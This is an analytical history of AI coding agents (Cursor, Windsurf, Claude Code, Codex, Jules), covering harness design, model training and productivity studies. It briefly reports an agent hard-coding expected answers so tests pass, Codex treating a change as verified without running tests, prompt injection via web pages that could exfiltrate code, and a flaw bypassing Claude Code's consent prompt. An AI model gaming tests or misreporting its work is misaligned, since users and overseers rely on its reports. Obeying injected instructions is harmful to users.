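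Neither startup credited Claude in its launch announcement. Codeium named no lab's model in its post and credited its own work on code search, compressing information, and combining the programmer's actions with the agent's. Cursor's announcement is a short list of features.

However, Anysphere had already described models as an obstacle in May 2024, when Sanger wrote that frontier models struggled with large edits and that this weakness was visible in coding agents. The release notes for version 0.44, Cursor's first major update to the agent, list GPT-4o support as new, so the preview presumably ran on other models, most likely Claude.

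Weaker evidence comes from early 2025, when soorfett, a user on Cursor's forum, summarized a Twitter thread in *Preview of version 47* about a coming agent mode that would use Claude 3.7 Sonnet for long and difficult tasks. If the summary is accurate, Anysphere was designing at least one version of its agent around a particular Anthropic model. But the summary is second-hand, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the successor to the model at issue here.

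The startups must have begun this work before the October model was released. Codeium could hardly have built an editor in 22 days, and its post describes years of work on the idea. Anysphere had released Composer months earlier. A plausible explanation is that both companies had most of a harness ready and the new model made the results good enough to release. They may also have tested the model before the public could, as Cognition did with OpenAI's o1. Competition may also explain the timing, since each company had a reason to release its agent first.

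To separate these explanations, someone could run the November 2024 version of Cascade or Cursor's agent on the same tasks with GPT-4o, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the October version. If the October model did much better than the others, it probably explains the timing. If all three did well, the new tools mattered more. Internal records would also help, for example if they showed that Anysphere had a working agent in September but held it back because it failed too often.

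The model probably affected when the agents came out, and the startups' earlier work probably explains why they could release them so quickly, though the dates alone are consistent with either explanation.

### Did Cursor make programmers faster?

Studies of Cursor's users can show whether the product helped, but they measure the combined effect of the model, the harness and the programmer, so they can't separate Anysphere's contribution from Anthropic's.

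The best-known experiment found that AI didn't make programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

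The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about these 16 people, who knew their large projects extremely well, but it is much weaker evidence about beginners or people working on small new projects.

Screen recordings suggest that programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. An editor lets a programmer catch a wrong step early, but on these projects the checking may have taken more time than the AI saved.

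Lack of practice with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of participants had used it before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount. The AI could also do part of the work. In early tests of agents working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects, but it left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

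METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI made tasks 18% faster for the returning programmers and 4% faster for the new ones, but both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. The intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

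METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others would not take part, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. People who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long a task took. By this time open-source programmers were increasingly using Claude Code and Codex, so the second experiment is even weaker evidence about Cursor in particular.

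Participants in a May 2026 survey reported much larger gains. They said AI made them three times as fast (the median estimate) and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of the change in value. Programmers in that experiment thought they were faster when they were slower, so the survey's self-reports are poor evidence of the size of the gain.

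*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies Cursor's longer-term effects on whole projects. The researchers identified 806 GitHub projects that contained a Cursor configuration file and treated the date it first appeared as the date of adoption. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such file but were similar in programming language and recent activity. They compared how the two groups changed over the same months, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

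In the first month after adoption, projects added roughly three to five times as much code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6% on average, while the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not clearly change. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30.3% and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41.6%, and both increases lasted.

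He and colleagues suggest that complicated code slowed later work. Their own estimates imply that this can't be the whole explanation, because complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit. Many programmers may have tried Cursor and then stopped using it. A configuration file shows only that somebody set the tool up. The gain in speed lasted longer in periods when people were still changing those files, but they may also have been working harder on the project in general at those times.

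The main findings stayed the same when He and colleagues looked separately at projects that adopted Cursor before and after the agent's release. This may mean that the agent added little to what Composer could already do, or that the earlier adopters started using the agent soon after it appeared.

A third study, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, was more favourable to the agent. It compared organizations that already used Cursor with others that did not. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post on Cursor's blog, reports that the organizations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after Agent became the default, relative to the trend in the others. The share of pull requests that programmers later reversed did not change significantly. The study covers tens of thousands of users, but this comparison used only 24 organizations that had Cursor,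 according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

The timing again makes it hard to tell whether the 39% is due to the model or the harness. Agent became Cursor's default mode on 19 February 2025, and five days later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave Cursor's users access to a better model.

More merged pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. MIT Sloan reports that in a study of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the gains from AI did not fully carry over to final products because people still had to do some of the later steps. This could be why some measures of Cursor's effect look so much better than others. METR measured how long programmers took to finish a task, including changes after review, while the most dramatic figure from He and colleagues is based on lines of code.

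### Cursor moves into the cloud

In October 2025 Anysphere released Cursor 2.0, which let users run several agents at once. Each agent could work on a remote machine or in a git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so agents did not overwrite each other's changes. The release also included Composer, the company's first coding model, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts Composer and multi-agent suite in Cursor 2.0*.

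By 2026 a user could agree on a plan with the agent in the editor, choose "Build in Cloud", and close the laptop while a cloud agent carried out the plan. Local agents ran commands in a sandbox that limited what they could do to the rest of the computer, and they could ask for permission to do more. Agents could also give parts of a task to subagents that worked in parallel. Cursor's release notes also describe a command-line version, which let programmers use the agent without the editor.

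Heavy users adopted these features much faster than others. In late June 2026, 81% of what Cursor calls power users were using subagents, compared with 15% of typical users. Cursor's figures for that month also show that longer conversations with cloud agents were more likely to lead to a pull request, but the share of those pull requests that people merged fell from 67% to 59% as conversations got longer. This may be because people have longer conversations about harder tasks.

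Windsurf changed in a similar way when Cognition added Devin to it in version 2.0. That release also included an "Agent Command Center", according to Product Hunt's *Windsurf*. In both editors, developers could now let an agent work unattended and then check the result.

Public data on Cursor mostly covers its cloud agent. In October 2026, Amplifying estimated that Cursor's background agent was signing about 376,000 public GitHub commits a week. This figure leaves out much of Cursor's use, because edits that people make with the local agent appear under their own names. The steep rise in commits during 2026 also doesn't measure how fast use of the agent grew, because Cursor only began signing the agent's work early that year.

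## Anthropic's Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, eleven months after Devin launched and three months after Windsurf and Cursor got their first agents. But by then Anthropic had already published a strong benchmark result with a very simple agent, and its own engineers had been using Claude Code for about three months.

### A benchmark agent with two tools

In October 2024 Anthropic tested its improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, using a harness it had designed for the model. Anthropic reported a score of 49%, against a previous best of 45%.

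The harness consisted of a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating and editing files. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model could choose another. A run ended when the model stopped on its own or used up its context window of 200,000 tokens. In one successful run of 12 steps, the model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code and ran the script again. Some other runs took more than 100 steps.

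Anthropic built this agent on SWE-agent's code, but without the Princeton group's special search commands. The score suggests that by late 2024 a strong model needed little help to find and fix bugs in a few well-known Python projects, which was bad news for any startup whose main asset was clever search tools.

Although the harness was small, Anthropic's engineers put a lot of work into it. They tested their tool descriptions on many tasks and rewrote them wherever the model misunderstood something. Models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so the engineers made the edit tool accept only full paths. The tool also replaced text only if it appeared exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error so that the model could try again. Anthropic did not measure how much these precautions added to the score.

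Other developers soon borrowed from this design, so Anthropic was supplying them with harness ideas as well as models. Engine Labs, a coding-agent startup, noticed that two new high-scoring entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard seemed to use Anthropic's published edit tool. The open-source agent OpenHands kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). Epoch AI's default harness for SWE-bench Verified also has an "Anthropic-style" editing tool.

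Still, in the same post Anthropic credited startups and open-source developers with large improvements from the harnesses they had built around the same model, and predicted that they would soon beat its own score of 49%.

Eleven months later, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, averaged over ten trials, again with only a shell and a tool for replacing text. Most of the 28-point gain probably comes from the model, since the tools stayed about the same, though the two harnesses may have differed in their details and contamination may have helped the newer model.

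### The prototype

Before Claude Code, Anthropic's researchers had an internal coding tool called Clide. Claude Code started as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer who joined the company from Meta in September 2024. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny says he wanted to learn how to use Anthropic's API, which outside developers use to send requests to Claude. He wrote a small program for the terminal because there he didn't have to design a user interface.

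When Cherny asked Claude what music he was listening to, it wrote a short script that opened his music player to find out. He had not thought of writing code to answer that question. Once he let the program edit code, he started using it every day.

Cherny released the tool inside Anthropic in November 2024, and 20% of the company's engineers used it on the first day. In a question to Cherny, the interviewer Casey Newton said half were using it by the fifth day, and Cherny did not correct him. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was surprised enough to ask Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

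People at Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code, because keeping it private might have given the company an advantage over competitors. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he favoured a launch because the tool had spread so fast internally. If Anthropic had kept it private, a comparison of release dates would have suggested that the company had no coding agent.

Anthropic released Claude Code internally in the same month that Windsurf launched Cascade and Cursor previewed its agent. The startups therefore released local agents publicly about three months before Anthropic did, but had working ones hardly any earlier. Cognition, however, had announced Devin six months before Cherny wrote his prototype.

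Cherny used Anthropic's public API for the prototype, "the same API that everyone else has access to", as he said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from the spring of 2025. Any startup could therefore have built the same thing with the same model.

It is harder to tell how good the early tool was, because Cherny's accounts differ. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he recalls that the first version could not really code, and that even in February 2025 it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. But in spring 2025 he told Latent Space that Claude had written 80 to 90% of Claude Code, with a lot of human review, and that he had not written a unit test by hand in many months.

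These figures cover slightly different things, but they are still hard to reconcile. Cherny may have overstated the tool's abilities while he was promoting it, or he may remember the early version as worse than it was because the current one is so much better. He also told Platformer that the models of late 2024 could do little more than "fancy autocomplete", which does not fit the 49% score on SWE-bench Verified. The early tool could probably do useful work under close supervision, much like Cursor's agent, and I know of no evidence that it did better.

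### How Claude Code works

To start Claude Code, a programmer opens a terminal in the project's folder and types a command. The harness loads a file called CLAUDE.md, where the user can keep standing instructions, and then runs the usual loop of model replies and tool calls.

The terminal gives the model a shell, so it can use nearly any program on the computer, including the project's tests and version control. It also lets people use Claude Code in a larger script. At Anthropic, an automated job asks Claude Code to check that comments match the code and to commit the corrections. A member of the finance staff gave Claude Code a data file and asked questions about its contents.

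To find code, the model runs ordinary text searches, reads the results and searches again. Early versions instead used an index of the codebase, as Cursor does. Cherny told Latent Space that repeated searching beat every alternative "by a lot", though he based this mostly on the team's impressions and on some internal benchmarks. An index also goes out of date as the code changes, and a company has to store it somewhere safe. Searching without an index takes more time and more tokens.

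This may still be consistent with Cursor's finding that semantic search helped its agent. Anthropic was choosing between two methods, but an agent that can search repeatedly might benefit from an index as an extra tool. Cursor's claim is better supported because it includes a number.

Claude Code was originally designed to read files freely but ask before editing one or running a command. Users could allow particular commands in advance or turn on automatic acceptance. Cherny's main worry about edits was that the model would do the wrong thing, and that this would be much harder to correct ten minutes later than straight away. Answer.AI's team had reached the same conclusion from using Devin.

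To compact long conversations, the team tried shortening old tool results and dropping old messages, but settled on asking Claude for a summary. Cat Wu, the product manager, acknowledged that after several summaries the model might forget part of the original request.

Claude can also start subagents. Before a difficult change, Cherny would ask for three or five subagents to investigate different approaches, and Claude would summarize the best one. By October 2025, the subagent that explores a codebase ran on the smaller and faster Haiku 4.5, according to a post by Wu quoted in Willison (2025). Claude Code, like Devin, was now dividing one job among several models.

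### The case for a thin harness

Cherny described Claude Code to Latent Space as "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". His team could train a new ability into the model, build it into the harness, or leave users to set it up with other tools. He expected better models to eventually make the last two options unnecessary. The team therefore rewrote the harness every few weeks, mostly to simplify it, and designed it for the models it expected six months later.

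A startup that only rents models can send feedback to the lab, as Cognition did, but it cannot decide what the next model learns. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Code every day and saw where the model failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, sometimes made a test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. The developer of a coding agent can instruct the model not to do this, but Anthropic could also train the next model not to.

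By July 2026 the team had removed parts of the harness. Willison (2026) interviewed Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar about these changes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

| Part of the harness | Earlier version | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Long, with many examples | 80% shorter for the newest models |
| Code search | Separate search tools | Ordinary shell commands |
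| File editing | Separate tool | Still there, mainly so users can see and approve each change |
| Risky actions | The user approves or refuses | A second model can decide |
| Subagents | Claude starts a few | Claude can also plan the work of many |

Shihipar said the examples had been holding back the newest models, because Claude's own ideas were more creative. Strict rules also caused trouble. For example, an instruction to always check user interface changes makes little sense when the user only wants one word replaced. Willison notes that OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and reduced token use by 41 to 66%.

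This is good evidence that advice written for one generation of models can hurt the next. A startup that had spent 2024 perfecting such advice would have had to discard much of it. But Claude Code still gives older models the full prompt, so the advice loses its value only when users move to better models, and a startup that offers cheap models alongside frontier ones still needs it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a Claude Sonnet, decides whether to allow risky actions. It looks at each proposed action and at what the user has asked for, so it can allow an upload to GitHub that the user requested and block one the user ruled out. Wu said her team had thousands of tests for auto mode and had paid outside testers to attack it. She claimed it was much safer than the average human reviewer against the main risks, but Anthropic had not yet published the results.

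So Anthropic shortened the instructions on how to program and added more controls to keep an unsupervised agent in check. Better models still need those controls, and may need more of them, because people leave better models unsupervised for longer. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed flaws that let a malicious project bypass Claude Code's request for consent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A month later, a packaging mistake at Anthropic exposed the product's source code. If Cherny was right that all the "secret sauce" was in the model, competitors gained little from the code.

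The startup Verdent argues for a richer harness. It tested its agent on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after removing all the advanced tools, leaving only a shell and tools to read, write and edit files, and the score hardly changed. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* attributes this to the benchmark, which Verdent considers far simpler than real software engineering, and says the full set of tools clearly helps with real work. The result could also be taken as support for Anthropic's approach.

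Verdent sells those tools, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, just as Anthropic has a reason to credit the model. But the objection is fair. SWE-bench scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform on a codebase with thousands of files that it has never seen. Cherny himself told Platformer that models still make mistakes in some customers' large, complicated codebases. To settle the matter, someone would have to repeat Verdent's experiment on tasks from private codebases of that kind.

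### From research preview to Slack

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, mentioning it in a single bullet point in the announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the next few weeks the team added automatic compaction, automatic acceptance of edits, saved commands and the ability to read web pages. Users paid for the tokens they used, about $6 a day on average.

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, together with the Claude 4 models. That autumn, it released the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers building their own agents, alongside Sonnet 4.5.

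By January 2026, people who had never programmed were using Claude Code to file taxes and monitor tomato plants, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*. Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for office work. The team led by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Cherny named Uber, Netflix and Spotify among the companies using Claude Code. Microsoft's engineers had also adopted it widely, although the company sells the competing GitHub Copilot.

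Claude Code gradually became less tied to the user's terminal. By mid-2026 programmers could use a phone to start a task in the cloud or control a session on a laptop at home. Auto mode, which Anthropic's staff had used since January, became public in March.

In early summer 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, which works in Slack and can watch a channel for bug reports, then open pull requests without being asked. Wu told Willison that an internal version accounted for 65% of the product engineering team's merged pull requests. She still preferred Claude Code for the most complex tasks, where the programmer works closely with the agent.

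Cognition had let users assign work to Devin from Slack in December 2024, about a year and a half earlier. Anthropic started with closely supervised work in the terminal and offered a product like Devin only once its models needed less supervision. Cognition was first, but Answer.AI's month with Devin suggests that the models of the time were not ready to work with so little supervision.

### Why adoption took off with Claude 4

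The team said outside adoption was slow until the Claude 4 models arrived in May 2025. Wu recalled that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet she read every permission request carefully and often refused, asking whether the model had checked particular files. Shihipar first heard about Claude Code from a friend around the time Opus 4 came out, and after trying it he decided he wanted to work at Anthropic.

If a better model turned a slow start into rapid growth while the harness stayed much the same, users had been waiting for that improvement in the model. This would also fit Wu's description, since an agent that needs correcting at every step saves little time.

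However, Anthropic ended the preview when it released the new models. Companies that avoid unfinished software could then adopt the product, and might have done so even with the old model.

The price may also have held people back. Outside users paid around $120 for 20 working days, while a Cursor subscription cost $20 a month. Anthropic's engineers used the tool for free and could take complaints straight to Cherny. It spread among them within days, although the model was older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows that a weaker model was good enough for some people, at least when they didn't have to pay for it.

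Claude 4 alone also cannot explain why programmers chose Claude Code over a startup's agent, because Anthropic sold the same models to other companies, and Cursor's users got a better agent too. The new model could still have helped Claude Code more, either because Anthropic had trained it for its own tools or because programmers no longer needed to watch every step in an editor. Monthly usage figures for Claude Code and Cursor from the spring of 2025, broken down by model, would help to separate these explanations. If use of both products jumped in May, the model was probably the main cause. A jump in Claude Code alone would suggest that the cause was its harness, its price or the end of the preview.

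## OpenAI Codex and Google Jules

Claude Code started in the terminal, where the programmer could watch it work. In May 2025, OpenAI opened Codex to the public and Google opened Jules. Both were cloud agents much closer to Devin. The user described a task, did something else, and came back to a proposed set of code changes. Codex, Jules and Devin are similar enough to compare feature by feature, which makes it easier to see which features Cognition, the maker of Devin, had first.

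### Three things called Codex

OpenAI has used the name Codex for a model, a terminal program and a cloud agent. The 2021 model powered the original GitHub Copilot, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) recounts. OpenAI deprecated it in 2023. Codex CLI, the open-source terminal agent whose loop Bolin describes, followed in April 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI released the cloud agent in ChatGPT on 16 May 2025, with a new model called codex-1.

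In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview from soon after the launch, product lead Alexander Embiricos says his team liked the old name and OpenAI had not been using it. He also says the terminal and cloud agents were still separate products. They had different default models, with Codex CLI using a smaller one based on o4-mini. OpenAI did not combine the two agents until around the start of September, so a claim about "Codex" from the summer of 2025 could refer to either one.

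### How the cloud agent worked

A user typed a request into ChatGPT and clicked "Code" to assign a task or "Ask" to ask a question about the codebase. OpenAI then started a container, an isolated environment on its own servers, with a copy of the repository. A script supplied by the user installed the packages the project needed. OpenAI then cut the internet connection before the model began to read files, edit them and run tests.

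According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task usually took 1 to 30 minutes. At the end, Codex saved its changes and wrote a summary that cited the relevant lines of code and test output. The user could ask for revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes to a local machine. Users could put project-specific instructions in an AGENTS.md file, much like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md.

Codex launched without internet access as a safety measure, because a web page can contain hidden instructions, and an agent that follows them might send private code to a stranger. The restriction also kept Codex from doing some of the work Cognition had shown Devin doing, such as reading documentation online or publishing a website. Codex could not have solved Cognition's "emoji" task as Devin did with o1-preview, by finding the answer on a GitHub page. OpenAI made internet access optional on 3 June,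 less than three weeks after the launch.

OpenAI's *Codex system card* lists four risks specific to the product, including that Codex might claim to have finished a task when it had not. The citations let users check for this. In Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, an interview recorded on launch day, one of the hosts describes a mild case. Codex could not work out how to run the tests in his Ruby project, so it checked only that the file's syntax was valid and treated the change as good. A user would have to read the cited output to notice that no test had run.

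OpenAI's early testers often found Codex disappointing. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's own engineers got more out of it because they started many tasks at once and kept whatever worked. The night before the launch, an engineer gave Codex a bug that had held up the team for hours and ran the same request four times, and one of the four attempts fixed it.

Users who can run many attempts cheaply don't have to predict which tasks an agent will complete, which Answer.AI's team could not do with Devin, but they do have to review the failures as well. During the Codex preview, OpenAI let people start about 60 tasks an hour at no extra charge. Liquid AI had paid $212 for Devin to try ten tasks. Some of the difference in experience may therefore come from OpenAI giving away computing time, not from a better agent.

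### What training added to o3

OpenAI made codex-1 by further training o3, its reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on real software tasks. The model attempts a task in a working copy of a project, a grader scores the result, and training makes behaviour that earns high scores more likely. OpenAI's launch post does not explain how the scoring worked. Embiricos told Latent Space that the team wanted a model that followed instructions and picked up a project's existing style by itself, because a maintainer may reject code even if it passes every test.

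Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, said in the Sequoia interview that o3 was already better at programming competitions than almost anyone at OpenAI. But it often wrote code that professional programmers would not merge. The extra training taught it to write short pull request descriptions, test its changes and report the results.

OpenAI had difficulty building training environments that resembled messy, real-world projects. When Wang looked at the code of a startup OpenAI had acquired, for example, he found no unit tests. The team used the same container system for training and for customers, so codex-1 ran for customers in the kind of environment it had been trained in.

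OpenAI published its scores in a chart, and *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures.

| Test | codex-1, medium effort | o3, high effort | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 72.1% | 69.7% | Not given |
| SWE-bench Verified, eight attempts | 83.8% | 83.6% | Not given |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | 75% | 70% | 67% |

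"Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI gave codex-1 up to 192,000 tokens of context and excluded 23 of the 500 benchmark tasks because they did not run on its systems. If codex-1 had failed all 23, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 69%.

With one attempt per task, codex-1 solved about 11 more of the 477 tasks than o3. This small gain could partly be chance, although codex-1 used a lower effort setting. With eight attempts, the two scored almost the same. This might mean that the training made the model more consistent without enabling it to solve new kinds of problem. But both eight-attempt scores were also close to 84%, roughly the highest possible score if the faulty tasks OpenAI later found are impossible, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

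The hosts of Latent Space wrote that Codex looked very similar to Devin on the surface, but that its training led to "remarkably improved benchmarks". The comparison with o3 doesn't support this, at least for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the ability that it measures was already in o3, which OpenAI also sold to outside developers. The benchmark also doesn't measure style, which was much of what the new training was meant to improve. OpenAI says codex-1 consistently produced cleaner patches than o3, but gives examples rather than a measured rate.

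Cognition had trained models for a particular agent before OpenAI did. It was already running Devin on models it had post-trained by September 2024, eight months before codex-1 appeared. OpenAI's advantage was that it could start from the full weights of its own best reasoning model, and its product team could ask for changes to the next one.

Soon after he joined, Josh Ma, who worked on the cloud agent, suggested adding a warning to the prompt because the model kept misusing a tool. Researchers objected that they should train the model to use the tool properly. The team likewise did not add a fixed planning stage, since an easy task doesn't need one and a hard task may need a new plan halfway through. Embiricos argued that if developers hard-code every step, the agent can only handle problems simple enough for the developers to think through themselves.

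Shawn Wang, a co-host who goes by swyx, pointed out that a prompt takes minutes to change, while a training fix requires collecting data, training the model and testing it again. Embiricos agreed that training fixes help only in the long term, and Ma admitted that he still argued for small guardrails to last until the next training run. A startup with a good harness could therefore fix a newly discovered weakness sooner than a lab, but the lab could make the fix part of the model.

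### Later Codex models

On 15 September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, which was trained in the same way as codex-1 but starting from GPT-5. It scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*. That score covers all 500 tasks, while codex-1's left out 23 that OpenAI couldn't run at the time, so the two aren't directly comparable. The real improvement was between one and six points, depending on how codex-1 would have done on those 23 tasks.

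OpenAI also tested GPT-5-Codex on refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), which companies would like to delegate. One task required passing a single variable through 232 files. The model completed 51.3% of the refactoring tasks.

GPT-5-Codex also varied its effort more than GPT-5 did. On the tenth of OpenAI staff requests where the model generated the least text, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the tenth where it generated the most, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) says the model sometimes worked for more than seven hours on a single task, but doesn't report how often runs that long succeeded.

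Some of the September improvements were to the environment Codex runs in rather than to the model. OpenAI began reusing prepared containers, which cut the median completion time for new tasks and follow-ups by 90%. Codex could now find and run a project's setup scripts by itself, and open a browser to check the websites it built. Cognition had spent years on similar problems with Devin's virtual machines, and OpenAI had to solve them too, even though it had its own frontier model.

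Later models were more closely tied to the harness. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first that OpenAI trained to continue a task across several context windows by compacting its earlier work. Claude Code's harness initially prompted a general model to do this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a single task can run to millions of tokens with compaction. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex, from December 2025, was better at compaction, large migrations and working in Windows.

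In February 2026 OpenAI added a desktop app and released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and much faster model for editing code in real time, which ran on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. According to a description from the same month that Willison quotes, the Codex models are trained with the harness present, and learn tool use, compaction and repeated checking that way. This is the shift from harness to model that Guo and colleagues describe. It also makes the models less useful to other companies. OpenAI recommended GPT-5-Codex only for use in Codex or similar tools, so a startup that wanted the full benefit had an incentive to make its harness resemble OpenAI's.

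OpenAI had already returned to specialized coding models with codex-1 and its successors when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026) overlooks those earlier models and presents GPT-5.3-Codex as the return, after three years of relying on general models. Vaughan's timeline does include the next change, GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026 without a Codex label. It scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and could also operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, has no Codex label either.

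Embiricos had told Latent Space in 2025 that OpenAI would put what it learnt from specialized models into its main ones. The newer models' names are consistent with that, but don't show how OpenAI trained them. If OpenAI did follow this plan, companies that pay to use its general models, including Cognition, also benefited somewhat from Codex's training.

### Jules

Google announced Jules as a Google Labs experiment in December 2024, the same month Cognition made Devin generally available. Jules entered public beta in May 2025, three or four days after OpenAI launched the Codex cloud agent. GitHub announced its Copilot coding agent the same week. In *Jules*, Willison (2025) remarked that everyone seemed to be releasing assistants that connect to a GitHub account and submit pull requests.

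Jules copies the user's repository to a virtual machine in Google's cloud. It reads the code and writes a plan, which the user can change before, during or after the work. Then it edits the files and returns the changes with an explanation, and the user can turn the changes into a pull request. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) lists typical jobs such as writing tests, fixing bugs and updating a project's dependencies. Jules can also turn a project's recent changes into an audio summary. The beta ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and was free for five tasks a day, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches coding agent Jules in beta with free daily tasks*.

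Showing the plan first helps only if the user can spot its mistakes. Someone who asks for something impossible, as Answer.AI's team did with Railway, may well approve a plan to do it.

There is little independent evidence of how well the beta worked. Willison tried it from his phone while travelling, pasting in a discussion from a GitHub issue with no other instructions. Jules produced a pull request whose tests did not pass. He had not reviewed the code in detail, and one task is far too few to estimate a success rate.

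Jules left beta on 6 August 2025, and Google began selling higher task limits through its AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions. Jules now used Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mode to write its plans, and it could also start from a GitHub issue and reuse the setup from an earlier task. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* says the beta produced over 140,000 "code improvements". The Google (2025) release notes describe these as public commits, which is more accurate, because a commit can make code worse and may never be merged into a project's main version.

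The number still roughly indicates how much people used Jules. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by a former OpenAI engineer who helped build Codex, reports that Codex opened 630,000 public pull requests in its first 53 days. Each pull request contains at least one commit, so Codex was clearly used far more. But the engineer also says he had never seen a product take off so fast just from appearing in a sidebar, in this case ChatGPT's. Codex's volume therefore owes a lot to ChatGPT's audience and is poor evidence that Codex was the better agent.

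In October 2025 Google added a command-line tool and an API so that programmers could start Jules tasks from a terminal or from their own software (Korevec, 2025, *New ways to build with Jules, our AI coding agent*). The next month Jed Borovik, the product lead, said in Latent Space's *Inside Google Labs* that his team had simplified the harness as Gemini improved. He also described a move from searching an index of the code to letting the model search for the relevant code itself. Anthropic's team had made the same choices for Claude Code, so the simpler design is less likely to be just a matter of Anthropic's taste. But both companies sell models, and neither published a test of the simpler design against the older one.

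It is unclear whether Google was still actively developing Jules in late 2026. A speaker profile that the conference organizer AI Engineer had online in September 2026 describes Jules in the present tense but its product director's work on it in the past tense. The present tense is weak evidence that Jules was still active, because people may not update a conference biography when a product closes. Google had meanwhile shifted its attention to a different coding product.

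### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Gemini CLI was Google's open-source terminal agent, comparable to Claude Code and Codex CLI. In May 2026 Google, which had by then hired some of Windsurf's leaders, announced that it would replace Gemini CLI for most users with Antigravity, which it calls an "agent-first development platform". According to sk, in *Google is Replacing Gemini CLI with Its New Antigravity Platform*, Antigravity consists of a desktop application and a terminal program, Antigravity CLI, which use the same harness to coordinate several agents.

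On 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI and Google's Gemini Code Assist extensions for code editors stopped working for people with free accounts or consumer subscriptions. Companies with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions kept their access, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. 9to5Google reported that a related tool that reviewed code on GitHub was due to shut down completely on 17 July.

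Google's stated reason was that one product would serve users better than several. FOSS Force (2026), a news site about open-source software, doubted this because Google was keeping Gemini CLI available to its paying business customers. It also noted that Antigravity CLI is not open source. Google's *An important update* says the replacement lacked some features at first but kept the most important ones, including subagents and extensions.

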